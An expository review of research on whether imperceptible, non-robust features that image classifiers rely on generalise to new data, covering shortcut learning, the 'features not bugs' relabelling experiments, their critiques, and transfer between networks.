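# Do patterns that only neural networks detect hold up on new data?

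## What is a predictive pattern that only a network detects?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. Networks that classify images often reach the right label partly through patterns that people do not notice or cannot interpret, such as a faint texture across the whole picture or a trace of the scanner that produced it. Some of these patterns belong to the thing in the picture and will still be present in images taken later or in another country. Others depend on one collection of images, and a network that relies on them can do very well in testing and then fail in use. Most of the evidence comes from image classification. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on network robustness, leaves open how far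 these findings apply to text or tables.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Developers train a neural network to do this using examples that already have labels. The network predicts a label for each example, a loss function measures how wrong the predictions are, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss. Developers want a low average loss over the data distribution, meaning all the inputs the network might receive, weighted by how often each occurs. They cannot compute that average, so they minimise the average over the training examples and hope the two are close.

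Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training does not favour the cues people would use, such as ears or a tail, over any other signal that lowers the loss.

To estimate the gap, developers usually split their collection at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the rest, the held-out test set. This exposes a network that has fitted accidents of its training examples, but not one that relies on a peculiarity of the whole collection, because the random split puts that peculiarity into both parts. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a small network they trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images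 with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location. It could also have solved the original problem by shape, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and no test on images with the original layout could have shown which rule it used. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it succeeds on held-out data but fails on systematically different data.

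Data from several environments can help identify patterns that may not hold on new data. An environment is a set of conditions under which people collect data, such as a hospital, a camera, a website or a period. A change of environment is a common cause of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a network trained on and the data it is later used on. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine photographs of cows from two countries, with green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% from the other. The link between cows and green is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which suggests that it comes from where people took the photographs and has little to do with what a cow is. They call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

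They also object to the routine shuffling of data. The NIST handwritten digits came from different writers working under different conditions. MNIST, the popular benchmark derived from NIST, mixes the writers evenly between training and test sets, which discards the information about what stays the same from writer to writer.

Keeping training environments separate helps only if misleading correlations differ between them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, assumes that these correlations vary across environments while the relevant ones stay fixed, and its experiments vary the misleading ones on purpose. A misleading correlation that is equally strong in every available environment will look just like a relevant one.

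### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues supplied definitions that researchers still use. They consider two classes, with a label y equal to +1 or −1, and pairs (x, y) of an input and its label that come from a distribution D. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number. It might measure how furry an animal looks, or it might add up pixel values in a way that means nothing to a person. After rescaling f to have mean 0 and variance 1, they call it ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

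E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over D. The product is positive whenever f has the same sign as the label, so a useful feature points to the right class on average. If the average is negative, −f is useful instead. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, use a version for many classes, in which a feature yields one number per class.

The definition of usefulness averages over only one distribution, so a feature that is useful on images from one hospital may not be useful on images from another.

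Robustness brings in a second idea. An adversarial perturbation is a tiny change to an input, computed to make a network give a wrong answer. A common limit for images is 4/255, or four grey levels per pixel on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). As Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain, most networks withstand a good deal of random noise, yet for virtually any input there is some small perturbation that changes the answer. Write Δ(x) for the set of allowed changes to x. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

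E[ the lowest value of y · f(x + δ), over all δ in Δ(x) ] ≥ γ.

A robust feature must still point to the right class on average after the worst allowed change to every input. A useful non-robust feature helps predict the class on ordinary inputs, but an adversary can change the inputs so that it points to the wrong class.

Suppose, as an artificial example, that a checkerboard of plus and minus signs is laid over images of 100 by 100 pixels. In class +1, each plus pixel is on average one grey level brighter than normal and each minus pixel one level darker. In class −1, the reverse is true. Each pixel also varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 50 levels. Nobody could see the checkerboard, and a guess from a single pixel would be right only 50.8% of the time. But if f adds up the deviations of all 10,000 pixels, each multiplied by its checkerboard sign, the class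 signal totals 10,000 in class +1 and −10,000 in class −1. The random variation largely cancels, leaving a standard deviation of 50 × √10,000 = 5,000. The signal is therefore two standard deviations from zero, and f gives the right class 97.7% of the time.

An adversary who may change each pixel by four levels can shift the sum by 40,000, four times the signal, and reverse the answer almost every time. Random changes of four levels up or down would typically shift it by about 400. After rescaling, the feature's usefulness is 0.89 on ordinary images and −2.68 under the worst perturbation. These numbers are idealised because real pixels do not vary independently. Still, the example broadly matches the account in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), which models non-robust features as weak, high-frequency signals (ones that change over very short distances in the image) that predict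 the label on clean inputs and that an adversary can easily disrupt.

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network rely less on such features. Developers add perturbed images to the training set, or replace the originals with them, and recompute the perturbations as the network changes. Training then minimises the network's loss under the worst allowed perturbation, and using the checkerboard sum would raise that loss more than lower it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that this protection may not extend to other types of perturbation.

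A feature that is useful on average can still mislead a network on particular images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unmodified photographs from ImageNet, a standard benchmark. The ordinary network alone was right on 5,002 of them, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 2,140. The researchers attribute the 2,140 cases to non-robust features that pointed to the wrong class. When they filtered out the fine detail, the ordinary network labelled up to 31.8% of those 2,140 images correctly. Misleading detail may not explain all of this improvement, because any small change to an image might correct a mistake made by a narrow margin.

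The definitions are imperfect. Ilyas and colleagues concede that adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one can produce a feature that formally counts as useful and non-robust, though it is hardly a hidden pattern in the data. Also, not every adversarial perturbation acts on a useful feature. Crawford and colleagues distinguish perturbations that alter predictive features from "adversarial bugs," which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

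### Imperceptible does not mean non-robust

Non-robust features are often imperceptible, and the literature tends to conflate the two properties. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, treat people's difficulty in recognising these features as a side effect of the features' brittleness. But a feature can have one property without the other, because perceptibility depends on human observers, while robustness depends on a function and a set of allowed changes.

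In the example of the stars and moons, someone sorting the pictures by shape may never notice that the stars contain more white pixels. A count of bright pixels is still robust, because a change of four grey levels cannot turn a black pixel white. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues likewise suggest that some very robust features may not be intuitive to people. Conversely, a feature that measures a faint but visible line is non-robust if the allowed changes are large enough to remove the line, even though anyone can see it.

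A robust feature can also be unreliable in new places. Grass behind a cow is easy to see and survives any tiny perturbation, but it doesn't help a network recognise a cow on a beach. Both definitions above average over the same distribution D, and the small changes in Δ do not include a move to another country. Conversely, Mouton and colleagues stress that extreme sensitivity to adversarial perturbations does not necessarily imply sensitivity to other shifts, so they test blur, noise and JPEG compression separately.

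### Where an imperceptible pattern can come from

The simplest origin of such a pattern is chance. A training set contains a limited number of images, and a network can combine their pixels in an enormous number of ways, so some combinations will match the labels by accident. With ten images and two equally likely labels, a meaningless yes-or-no feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching every label. Among 10,000 such features, about ten will match perfectly, but they will do no better than guessing on the next ten images.

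A pattern may instead be a source trace, which reflects how or where the data was recorded or processed. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. A radiologist can see a metal token, but sensor noise and file compression can leave traces that no radiologist would notice.

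A third possibility is a processing artefact, a systematic pattern that an instrument or a network creates as it interacts with its input. Lens flare, for example, appears when bright light enters a camera but is not part of the scene. An artefact recurs whenever the same apparatus processes the same kind of input, and it can carry real information about that input.

Finally, the pattern may be a lasting property of the object, such as a fine texture in tissue that people cannot make out. Such a property doesn't depend on which camera takes the picture, but it may be only part of what the label means. Geirhos and colleagues found that standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Elephants do have that texture, but the networks get the label wrong because they ignore shape.

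A large held-out test set can rule out chance as the origin of a pattern. But source traces, processing artefacts and lasting properties all recur in new examples from the same collection, so the test set cannot distinguish between these three origins.

### Erased signals and changed links

A distribution shift can make a pattern fail by erasing its signal. If someone blurs the checkerboard images by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels, the two plus pixels and the two minus pixels cancel, and no classifier can recover the class from what remains. JPEG compression can have a similar effect because it discards fine detail.

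Alternatively, the signal may survive while its link to the label changes. A network that has learned to associate one scanner's noise with pneumonia will still detect that noise after the hospital moves the scanner to a clinic for routine check-ups, where most patients are healthy. A changed link can make the feature less accurate than a coin toss, whereas erasure only makes it useless.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, draw a closely related distinction between "diversity shift", where some feature values occur in only one of two environments, and "correlation shift", where feature values occur in both but go with the labels at different rates. These categories don't exactly match erased signals and changed links, because a switch from photographs to drawings is a diversity shift that adds new values as well as removing old ones. Their estimates show that a changed link can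 be hard to see, since they found a non-trivial correlation shift between ImageNet and a variant, ImageNet-V2, even though people can barely see a difference between the two.

### An example with two cues

Suppose two classes are equally common and a network can use two cues, each coded +1 or −1. A visible cue matches the label 85% of the time everywhere. An invisible trace matches the label 95% of the time at source A and 10% of the time at source B. Given the label, the two cues are independent.

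The best classifier for source A weights each cue by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. The weights are ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for the visible cue and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the trace. The classifier adds the weighted cues and takes the sign of the total:

score = 1.73 × visible cue + 2.94 × trace.

When the cues disagree, the total is 1.21 in the direction of the trace, so the classifier's prediction always matches the trace. The visible cue affects only the classifier's confidence, and the classifier is as accurate as it would be with the trace alone.

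| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the visible cue alone | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy of both cues, weighted for A | 95% | 10% |
| Usefulness of the visible cue | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Usefulness of the trace | 0.9 | −0.8 |

The combined classifier would do ten percentage points better on held-out data from A, but 75 points worse at B. Its confidence would not reveal the problem. When both cues agree, its score corresponds to a 99% chance of being right. That is accurate at A, but at B the classifier is right in only 39% of such cases.

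With ±1 coding, usefulness, E[y · f(x)], is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, so the trace's usefulness falls from 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 to 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.8 at B. The trace is still informative there, because a classifier that reversed the trace's sign would be right 90% of the time. If the shift had erased the trace, so that its value was 0, the visible cue would have determined the network's predictions and accuracy would have been 85%.

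Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, analyse a general form of this two-cue problem. In one of their cases, the stable cue is wrong 25% of the time, while the unstable cue is wrong 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other. A classifier trained in the ordinary way follows the unstable cue and is wrong 90% of the time once that cue's link to the label flips. Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier run the experiment with real networks, using handwritten digits with a colour, red or green, as the trace. The networks reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% after the colour link reversed. Networks that saw the same digits in grey scored 73.5% and 73.0% respectively.

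## Are these patterns just noise in the training images?

An adversarial example is an input with an adversarial perturbation. Researchers long tended to treat such examples as accidents, caused either by quirks of the training images or by the large number of pixel values in an image. If that view is right, the imperceptible patterns that perturbations act on don't help a network classify images outside the training set.

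Ilyas and colleagues describe several versions of this view. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin proposed in 2016 that adversarial examples come from overfitting. On their account, the boundary that a network draws between two classes extends into regions with no training images and can pass very close to real images. If so, methods that stop a network from fitting accidents of its training set should reduce the problem. Other researchers attributed adversarial examples to the number of dimensions. They showed that for certain data distributions, any boundary lies close to a large share of the inputs, so no classifier can withstand small perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues object that this argument cannot fully explain what happens in practice, because adversarial training produces reasonably robust networks on standard image collections.

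A later explanation also relies on the shape of the decision boundary. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir and Melamed (2021) argue that training first pulls the boundary close to the low-dimensional surface on which natural images lie, then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that each training image ends up on the correct side. A tiny step off the surface would then cross the boundary, which would explain why perturbations are so small and look like random noise rather than the target class.

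### Two worlds

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply to comments on their paper, describes two possible worlds. In World 1, adversarial perturbations exploit directions that are irrelevant to telling the classes apart, and networks with fewer bugs might not be vulnerable to them. In World 2, perturbations exploit features that help to classify new, unmodified images.

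These worlds lead to different predictions about what a new network could learn from adversarial examples. Suppose a network separates cats from dogs with a score that is positive for cats. The score is the sum of a visible cue, about +1 or −1, and 1,000 times some quantity f. In World 1, f is almost exactly zero in every natural photograph. An adversary who raises f by 0.01 still adds 10 to the score, enough to make the network classify any dog as a cat. A new network trained on many such images, each labelled with the adversary's target class, could learn that a positive f means cat. But it would do no better than chance on ordinary photographs, because f is almost exactly zero in them. In World 2, f tends to be slightly higher in real cats than in real dogs, so the new network would do better than chance.

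Some adversarial examples can come from useful features while others do not, and Engstrom and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that overfitting alone can produce them. The task was to separate all-white images from all-black ones, with slight pixel noise and with the wrong label on 10% of the images. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted almost all the labels, including the wrong ones. The network was robust after a single pass through the training data, but by the end of training, changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image.

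### Training on relabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues used two image collections to test whether World 2 exists in real photographs. CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and planes. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.

The researchers first trained a network on the ordinary images, then chose a target class for every training image. For one new training set, they drew the target at random from all the classes, so about one CIFAR-10 image in ten kept its own label by chance. For another, they used the next class in the list, so the target for every cat was "deer".

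Next, they changed each image in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most reduced the original network's loss for the target class. For CIFAR-10, they limited the total change to ε = 0.5 in L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with those values scaled from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, counting three colours per pixel, so the largest allowed change, spread evenly, would move each value by 0.5/√3,072, or about 0.009. That is a little over 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. People can hardly tell the result from the original.

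Finally, the researchers labeled each perturbed image with its target class, trained a new network on these images alone, and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

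Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less obvious. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes it draws on, so a network that always predicted "dog" might score about 58%. But neither relabelled set could train a network to do this, because random targets make all nine labels about equally common and fixed targets give every dog the label of another animal.

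A pattern that matched the labels only by luck in the original training images could not have produced these results. The perturbations might have copied it into the relabelled images, but it would not have helped classify test images that neither network had trained on. Overuse of a popular test set does not explain the results either, since the new networks also scored far above chance on CIFAR-10.1, a separately built test set.

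The experiment with fixed targets is the stronger test. With random targets, an image's visible content has almost nothing to do with its label, so a new network may learn from the perturbations only because little else predicts the label. With fixed targets, it can instead learn the easy visible rule that things that look like cats are called "deer". This rule fits every training image, but a network that adopts it will get essentially every ordinary test image wrong. The new network still classified 43.7% of those images correctly, so it must have learned a good deal from the perturbations.

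The formal definitions allow features that combine a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one. Fixed targets also exclude them. A perturbation would flip only the fragile part, leaving the useful part paired with the wrong label, and a network that learned that pairing would fail on ordinary images.

The accuracies in the table do not measure how much of an ordinary network's performance comes from non-robust features. The new networks learned these features from perturbations computed against one particular network, and when the targets were fixed, the visible content of the images was also misleading.

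### What happens with a robust network's perturbations

Something in the procedure itself might have produced the effect, so Ilyas and colleagues repeated it using an adversarially trained network to compute the perturbations. Small perturbations generally do not change such a network's predictions, so the relabelled images should contain no strong non-robust signal for the target class. At the end of training, new networks trained on these images had only 25.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones, though accuracy had been higher earlier. The researchers had no fair way to choose when to stop, because any images they set aside for this would have had the same altered labels.

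They also examined which rule the new networks had learned from the fixed targets. They scored the networks' answers on ordinary test images against both the true classes and the shifted ones, where "deer" counted as the right answer for a cat.

| Network that made the perturbations | Answers matching the true class | Answers matching the shifted class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.7% | 16.2% |
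| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the perturbations contained little non-robust signal, the new network mostly learned the visible rule. When an ordinary network had made the perturbations, the new network's answers matched the true class far more often than the shifted class, although about 40% matched neither.

This preference for the perturbations depends on the details of the experiment. Nakkiran repeated the test with fixed targets, using a smaller network and larger perturbations. With an L2 limit of 2.5, 33.2% of answers matched the true class and 27.3% the shifted class. With a limit of eight grey levels per pixel instead, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the network followed the visible rule more often. Even then, it matched the true class more than twice as often as chance, whereas a network that had learned only the visible rule would have scored close to zero.

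Other researchers have replicated the basic finding. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), an exchange of comments in the online journal *Distill*, reports that Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh were both sceptical at first, and that each reproduced the results independently. None of the commentators' attempts at replication failed.

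### Rebuilding the training set

The relabelling experiment adds a faint signal to otherwise unchanged images. Ilyas and colleagues also tried to rebuild a whole training set to contain only the features that one network used.

A typical image classifier ends with a simple step, in which it computes a weighted sum of a list of numbers for each class. This list is the network's representation of the image, and each number in it is the value of one feature. Write g(x) for the representation of a training image x. The researchers took another training image at random and altered it over 1,000 steps to make its representation as close as possible to g(x). In other words, they looked for an image z that minimises

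‖g(z) − g(x)‖₂,

the L2 distance between the two representations. They then gave z the label of x.

The features the network uses should now predict the label about as well as before. Everything else in z comes from the randomly chosen starting image, so it should be unrelated to the label. This is only approximately true, because the researchers had to assume that altering the image doesn't change features outside the representation.

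When an ordinary network supplies the representation, the rebuilt images look more like their starting images than like x, so people see a picture with an unrelated label. Ilyas and colleagues call these images the non-robust dataset, and they call the images rebuilt with an adversarially trained network the robust dataset. They also made a version of each dataset that started from random noise instead of photographs. They then trained new networks in the ordinary way on each CIFAR-10 version and tested them on the original test images, with and without perturbations.

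| Training | Unperturbed test images | Perturbed, ε = 0.25 | Perturbed, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Non-robust dataset, built from images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Non-robust dataset, built from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |
| Robust dataset, built from images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
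| Robust dataset, built from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |

Most strikingly, a network trained on pictures whose visible content had no systematic connection to their labels scored 87.68% on ordinary test images, a loss of fewer than eight percentage points. The version built from noise scored only 45.60%, possibly because its images differ so much from real photographs.

A network trained in the ordinary way on the version of the robust dataset built from noise correctly classified 48.27% of test images perturbed with ε = 0.25, compared with 4.49% after ordinary training on the original images. Both networks were trained with the same kind of method, so the difference in vulnerability must come largely from the images. The robustness carried over only partly to new images. The network correctly classified 77.33% of the perturbed rebuilt images it had trained on, 62.49% of perturbed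 rebuilt images it had not seen, and 48.27% of perturbed ordinary test images.

Later researchers have doubted even this degree of robustness. A network can appear robust because an attack misses a damaging perturbation. One cause is obfuscated gradients, where the network's loss gives the attack no useful direction. Ilyas and colleagues had tried attacks of up to 2,500 steps, but *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) found that training data alone can cause obfuscated gradients and re-examined the robust dataset for that reason. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made their own robust datasets, trained networks on them and tested those networks with AutoAttack, a more reliable combination of attacks. With changes of up to four grey levels per pixel, they measured an accuracy of 12.37%, compared with 14.35% under the kind of attack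 that Ilyas and colleagues had used. They conclude that networks trained on a robust dataset can hardly match the robustness of the adversarially trained network used to make it.

These doubts do not affect the non-robust dataset, because its 87.68% accuracy comes from unperturbed test images and does not depend on attack strength. Li and colleagues criticise that dataset on other grounds. They trained networks on it with self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with that from ordinary images. Across three self-supervised methods and ordinary supervised training on CIFAR-10, the worst result was 79% of the accuracy from ordinary images with the robust dataset and 31% with the non-robust dataset. They argue that non-robust features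 are shortcuts that work only for one way of training and "do not really capture the essence of the images."

Part of this gap probably comes from how the non-robust dataset was built. Each image looks like a randomly chosen starting image, so a method that learns to represent visible content will represent something unrelated to the label. The finding still suggests that non-robust features are less widely useful than robust ones. But a pattern can predict the labels of unseen images without helping a network fill in missing patches, so the finding does not show that these features are noise.

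### Do robust features leak into the perturbations?

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a more direct objection to the relabelling experiment. The perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features that the new network learns from.

An example from the researchers' reply shows how this could happen. Suppose a feature f is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an adversary can shift it by at most 0.1, so it is clearly robust. With random targets, f starts out uncorrelated with the new label y. But the perturbation shifts f by up to 0.1 towards the target, so E[y · f] can rise from 0 to 0.1. This may be enough for a new network to learn that a high f means cat. That rule would then work perfectly on ordinary images, where f is always +1 or −1, even though f was only weakly correlated with the label in the training images.

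With fixed targets, every cat has the label "dog" and every dog has the label "cat". The correlation between f and the label starts at −1, and the perturbation can raise it only to −0.9. A network that used f would learn the rule backwards and get ordinary images wrong.

To measure the leak, Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, one for each class. Because the features were linear, Goh could verify their robustness mathematically. Goh then trained a new linear classifier on the images with random targets, using only these features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but the total for CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, and 88% matches the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The 23.5% is a lower bound on the leak, since more complex robust features could also leak. The same kind of classifier reached only 6.81%, which is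 below chance, when trained on the images with fixed targets.

Engstrom and colleagues accept the objection and say it was one of their main reasons for including fixed targets. Goh similarly advises caution about the results with random targets, but finds it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the accuracy with fixed targets. The 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets is therefore stronger evidence than the 63.3% with random targets.

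The same caution applies to later work by Mouton and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with only random targets on five collections of medical images. Their models beat chance on all five, reaching 59.24% accuracy on a set of tissue images where guessing would give 11%. Leaked robust features may account for some of that margin.

### Is the new network copying the original one?

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) offers another interpretation, that the relabelling experiment is an indirect form of distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the behaviour of another. Wallace argued that because the original network determines which perturbation goes with which label, its knowledge could pass to the new network through the wrong labels. Perturbations would be just one way of passing it on.

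Wallace supported this with an experiment without perturbations. A network trained briefly on CIFAR-10 reached 63.1% accuracy on the test set. Wallace used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

In a stranger version, Wallace trained a network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and had it label the pictures in FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, as digits. It might label a dress as an 8. Wallace then trained a new network on only the clothing images with these meaningless labels, and it recognised 91.04% of real handwritten digits. When Wallace adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothing images to match MNIST, the figure rose to 94.5%.

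Another of Wallace's examples shows that a network can pass on pure noise. Wallace gave random labels to 32 randomly placed points in a square and trained a small network until it memorised them all. A new network, trained only on adversarial examples of these points with the wrong labels, got 23 of the 32 original labels right. Coin tosses would do that well only about 1% of the time. Since the original labels were random, the new network had recovered part of what the first one memorised.

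But Wallace tested this network on the same points that the original network had memorised. On new points with random labels, both networks could only have guessed. Ilyas and colleagues tested on photographs that neither network had trained on, so their new networks would have scored no better than chance if they had learned only distilled noise.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues also note that they found the same effect when the new network had a different architecture from the original, so the new network cannot simply be recovering the original's weights. They say that if distillation means learning the features the original network used, then it is the same as their hypothesis, and learning those features can produce good accuracy on new images only if they are useful there. They add that Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled the original network but taught a new one almost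 nothing about the true classes, so agreement with the original network is not enough to make a new network succeed.

Theoretical work fits this reading. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proved that, for a simplified type of network, perturbations contain enough information about the classes for a new network to generalise. Under the paper's assumptions, a network trained on mislabelled adversarial examples makes the same predictions as one trained on correctly labelled ordinary images. An earlier paper, *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, reached a similar result under more restrictive assumptions and found that even perturbations of a few pixels can contain enough information.

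Wallace's experiments change what the relabelling result is evidence for. The new network's success reflects what the original network learned from its training images, which isn't necessarily a property of the objects in the pictures.

### The same collection on both sides of the test

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example they use against Wallace. A moderately accurate network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass as a frog. A new network trained on such mistakes will also associate green with frogs, and will therefore label some test images correctly.

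An imperceptible trace of the images' source could affect the relabelling experiment in the same way. If most of the frog pictures came from one website that compressed images distinctively, perturbations towards "frog" could imitate the faint marks of that compression. The new network would then learn to associate the marks with frogs, which would help it recognise the frogs in the test set because they would have the marks too.

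The experiments therefore show that networks use non-robust patterns, invisible to people, that predict the labels of unseen images from the same collection. Chance regularities in the training sample could not do that. But the experiments, like any test on held-out images, cannot show whether the patterns came from the animals themselves or from how people gathered and processed the photographs.

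## Do other networks and people find the same patterns?

A pattern that one network uses to classify images may be peculiar to that network. Training starts from random weights, and two runs on the same images end with different weights, so what each network responds to depends partly on chance. If several networks trained separately respond to the same faint pattern, the pattern is more likely to be in the images. Scientists similarly trust a measurement more when different instruments agree on it.

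### Adversarial examples that fool several networks

Researchers have known since 2013 that an adversarial example computed for one network often causes errors in others, an effect they call transfer. It occurs between networks with different numbers of layers and even between networks trained on different images. When the training images differ, an accident in one network's images cannot easily explain the other network's error.

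Transfer is stronger evidence when the networks make the same mistake. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, and two networks might both fail on a damaged image for unrelated reasons. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives one particular wrong answer, and two networks are much less likely to both give that answer by coincidence.

Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by shared non-robust features. If they are right, the network designs, or architectures, that are most easily fooled by another network's adversarial examples should also learn the most from its relabelled images. To test this, they used a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers, to make relabelled images with fixed targets, then trained a network of each of five architectures on them. The better an architecture did on ordinary test photographs after this training, the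 more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinary networks of that architecture.

Five architectures are a small sample, and the result doesn't show why some share more features with the ResNet-50 than others. Networks with similar designs may rely on similar signals, in which case part of the agreement would come from the designs rather than the images.

Nakkiran also derived a practical consequence of shared features from the relabelling experiment, without running a new one. If an attacker perturbed every training image towards the next class in the list but kept the correct labels, the result would be the relabelling experiment with the classes renamed. A network trained on these images should therefore give ordinary test images the label of the preceding class 43.7% of the time, calling cats birds and dogs deer. Nobody inspecting the training set would find a wrong label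 or a visibly altered picture.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran found a way to build adversarial examples that fool one chosen network and almost no others. An ordinary targeted attack changes an image x in small steps that reduce L(f, x, t), the loss of the attacked network f for the target class t. These steps may add real signs of the target class. For example, an attack meant to make the network label a dog as a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky.

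To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on CIFAR-10, with the same architecture as f but new random starting weights. The modified attack reduces

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y) over the ten other networks fᵢ,

where y is the true class. A bluer dog would raise the loss of the other ten networks, so the attack has to find a change that affects f alone. After each step, it pulls the image back within the size limit.

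Nakkiran then tried the examples on a newly trained network that had not been used to build them. In a separate test, Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets and measured how well a network trained on the examples classified ordinary photographs. Nakkiran used the same two size limits as before, 8/255 per pixel value (an L∞ limit) and an L2 norm of 2.5.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Accuracy of a network trained on the examples |
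|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The modified attack fooled the network it was aimed at almost as often as the ordinary one, but a new network trained on its examples learned almost nothing about the true classes. The new network learned the misleading visible rule instead, and 75.9% of its answers under the L∞ limit matched the shifted class. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and found a similar drop in accuracy, from 33.4% to 7.8% with fixed targets and from 62.0% to 11.3%, close to chance, with random targets.

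Nakkiran's task with all-black and all-white images shows how such bugs can arise. To fit the mislabelled images, the network has to change its answer abruptly around individual training images, so almost every image ends up very close to one that the network gets wrong. According to Nakkiran, the effect requires both the pixel noise and the wrong labels. The classes contain no fragile signal that could explain it.

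Nakkiran also considers the formal definition of a non-robust feature empty, because artificial features can satisfy it in any dataset. The definition therefore cannot show whether a particular dataset has fragile patterns. Testing whether separate networks learn the same thing avoids this problem.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accepted that these examples are bugs. They pointed out that the examples fit the trend across the five architectures, since they don't fool other networks and a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images. Both sides therefore agree that some adversarial examples are bugs and others use real patterns in the data, but how common each kind is remains an open question.

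### How many adversarial examples are bugs?

Crawford and colleagues estimated this by comparing the attacked network with four others, which had the same architecture and training but different random starting weights. They averaged the four networks' outputs and measured how far a perturbation moved this average. Their measure of distance, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. They then divided by the typical distance between real images of the two classes involved:

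score = (distance between original and perturbed image) / (typical distance between real images of the two classes).

If a perturbation turns a cat into a "dog", a score near 1 means it changed the four networks' outputs about as much as replacing the cat with a real dog would. A score near 0 means the other networks barely responded, so the perturbation probably exploited a bug.

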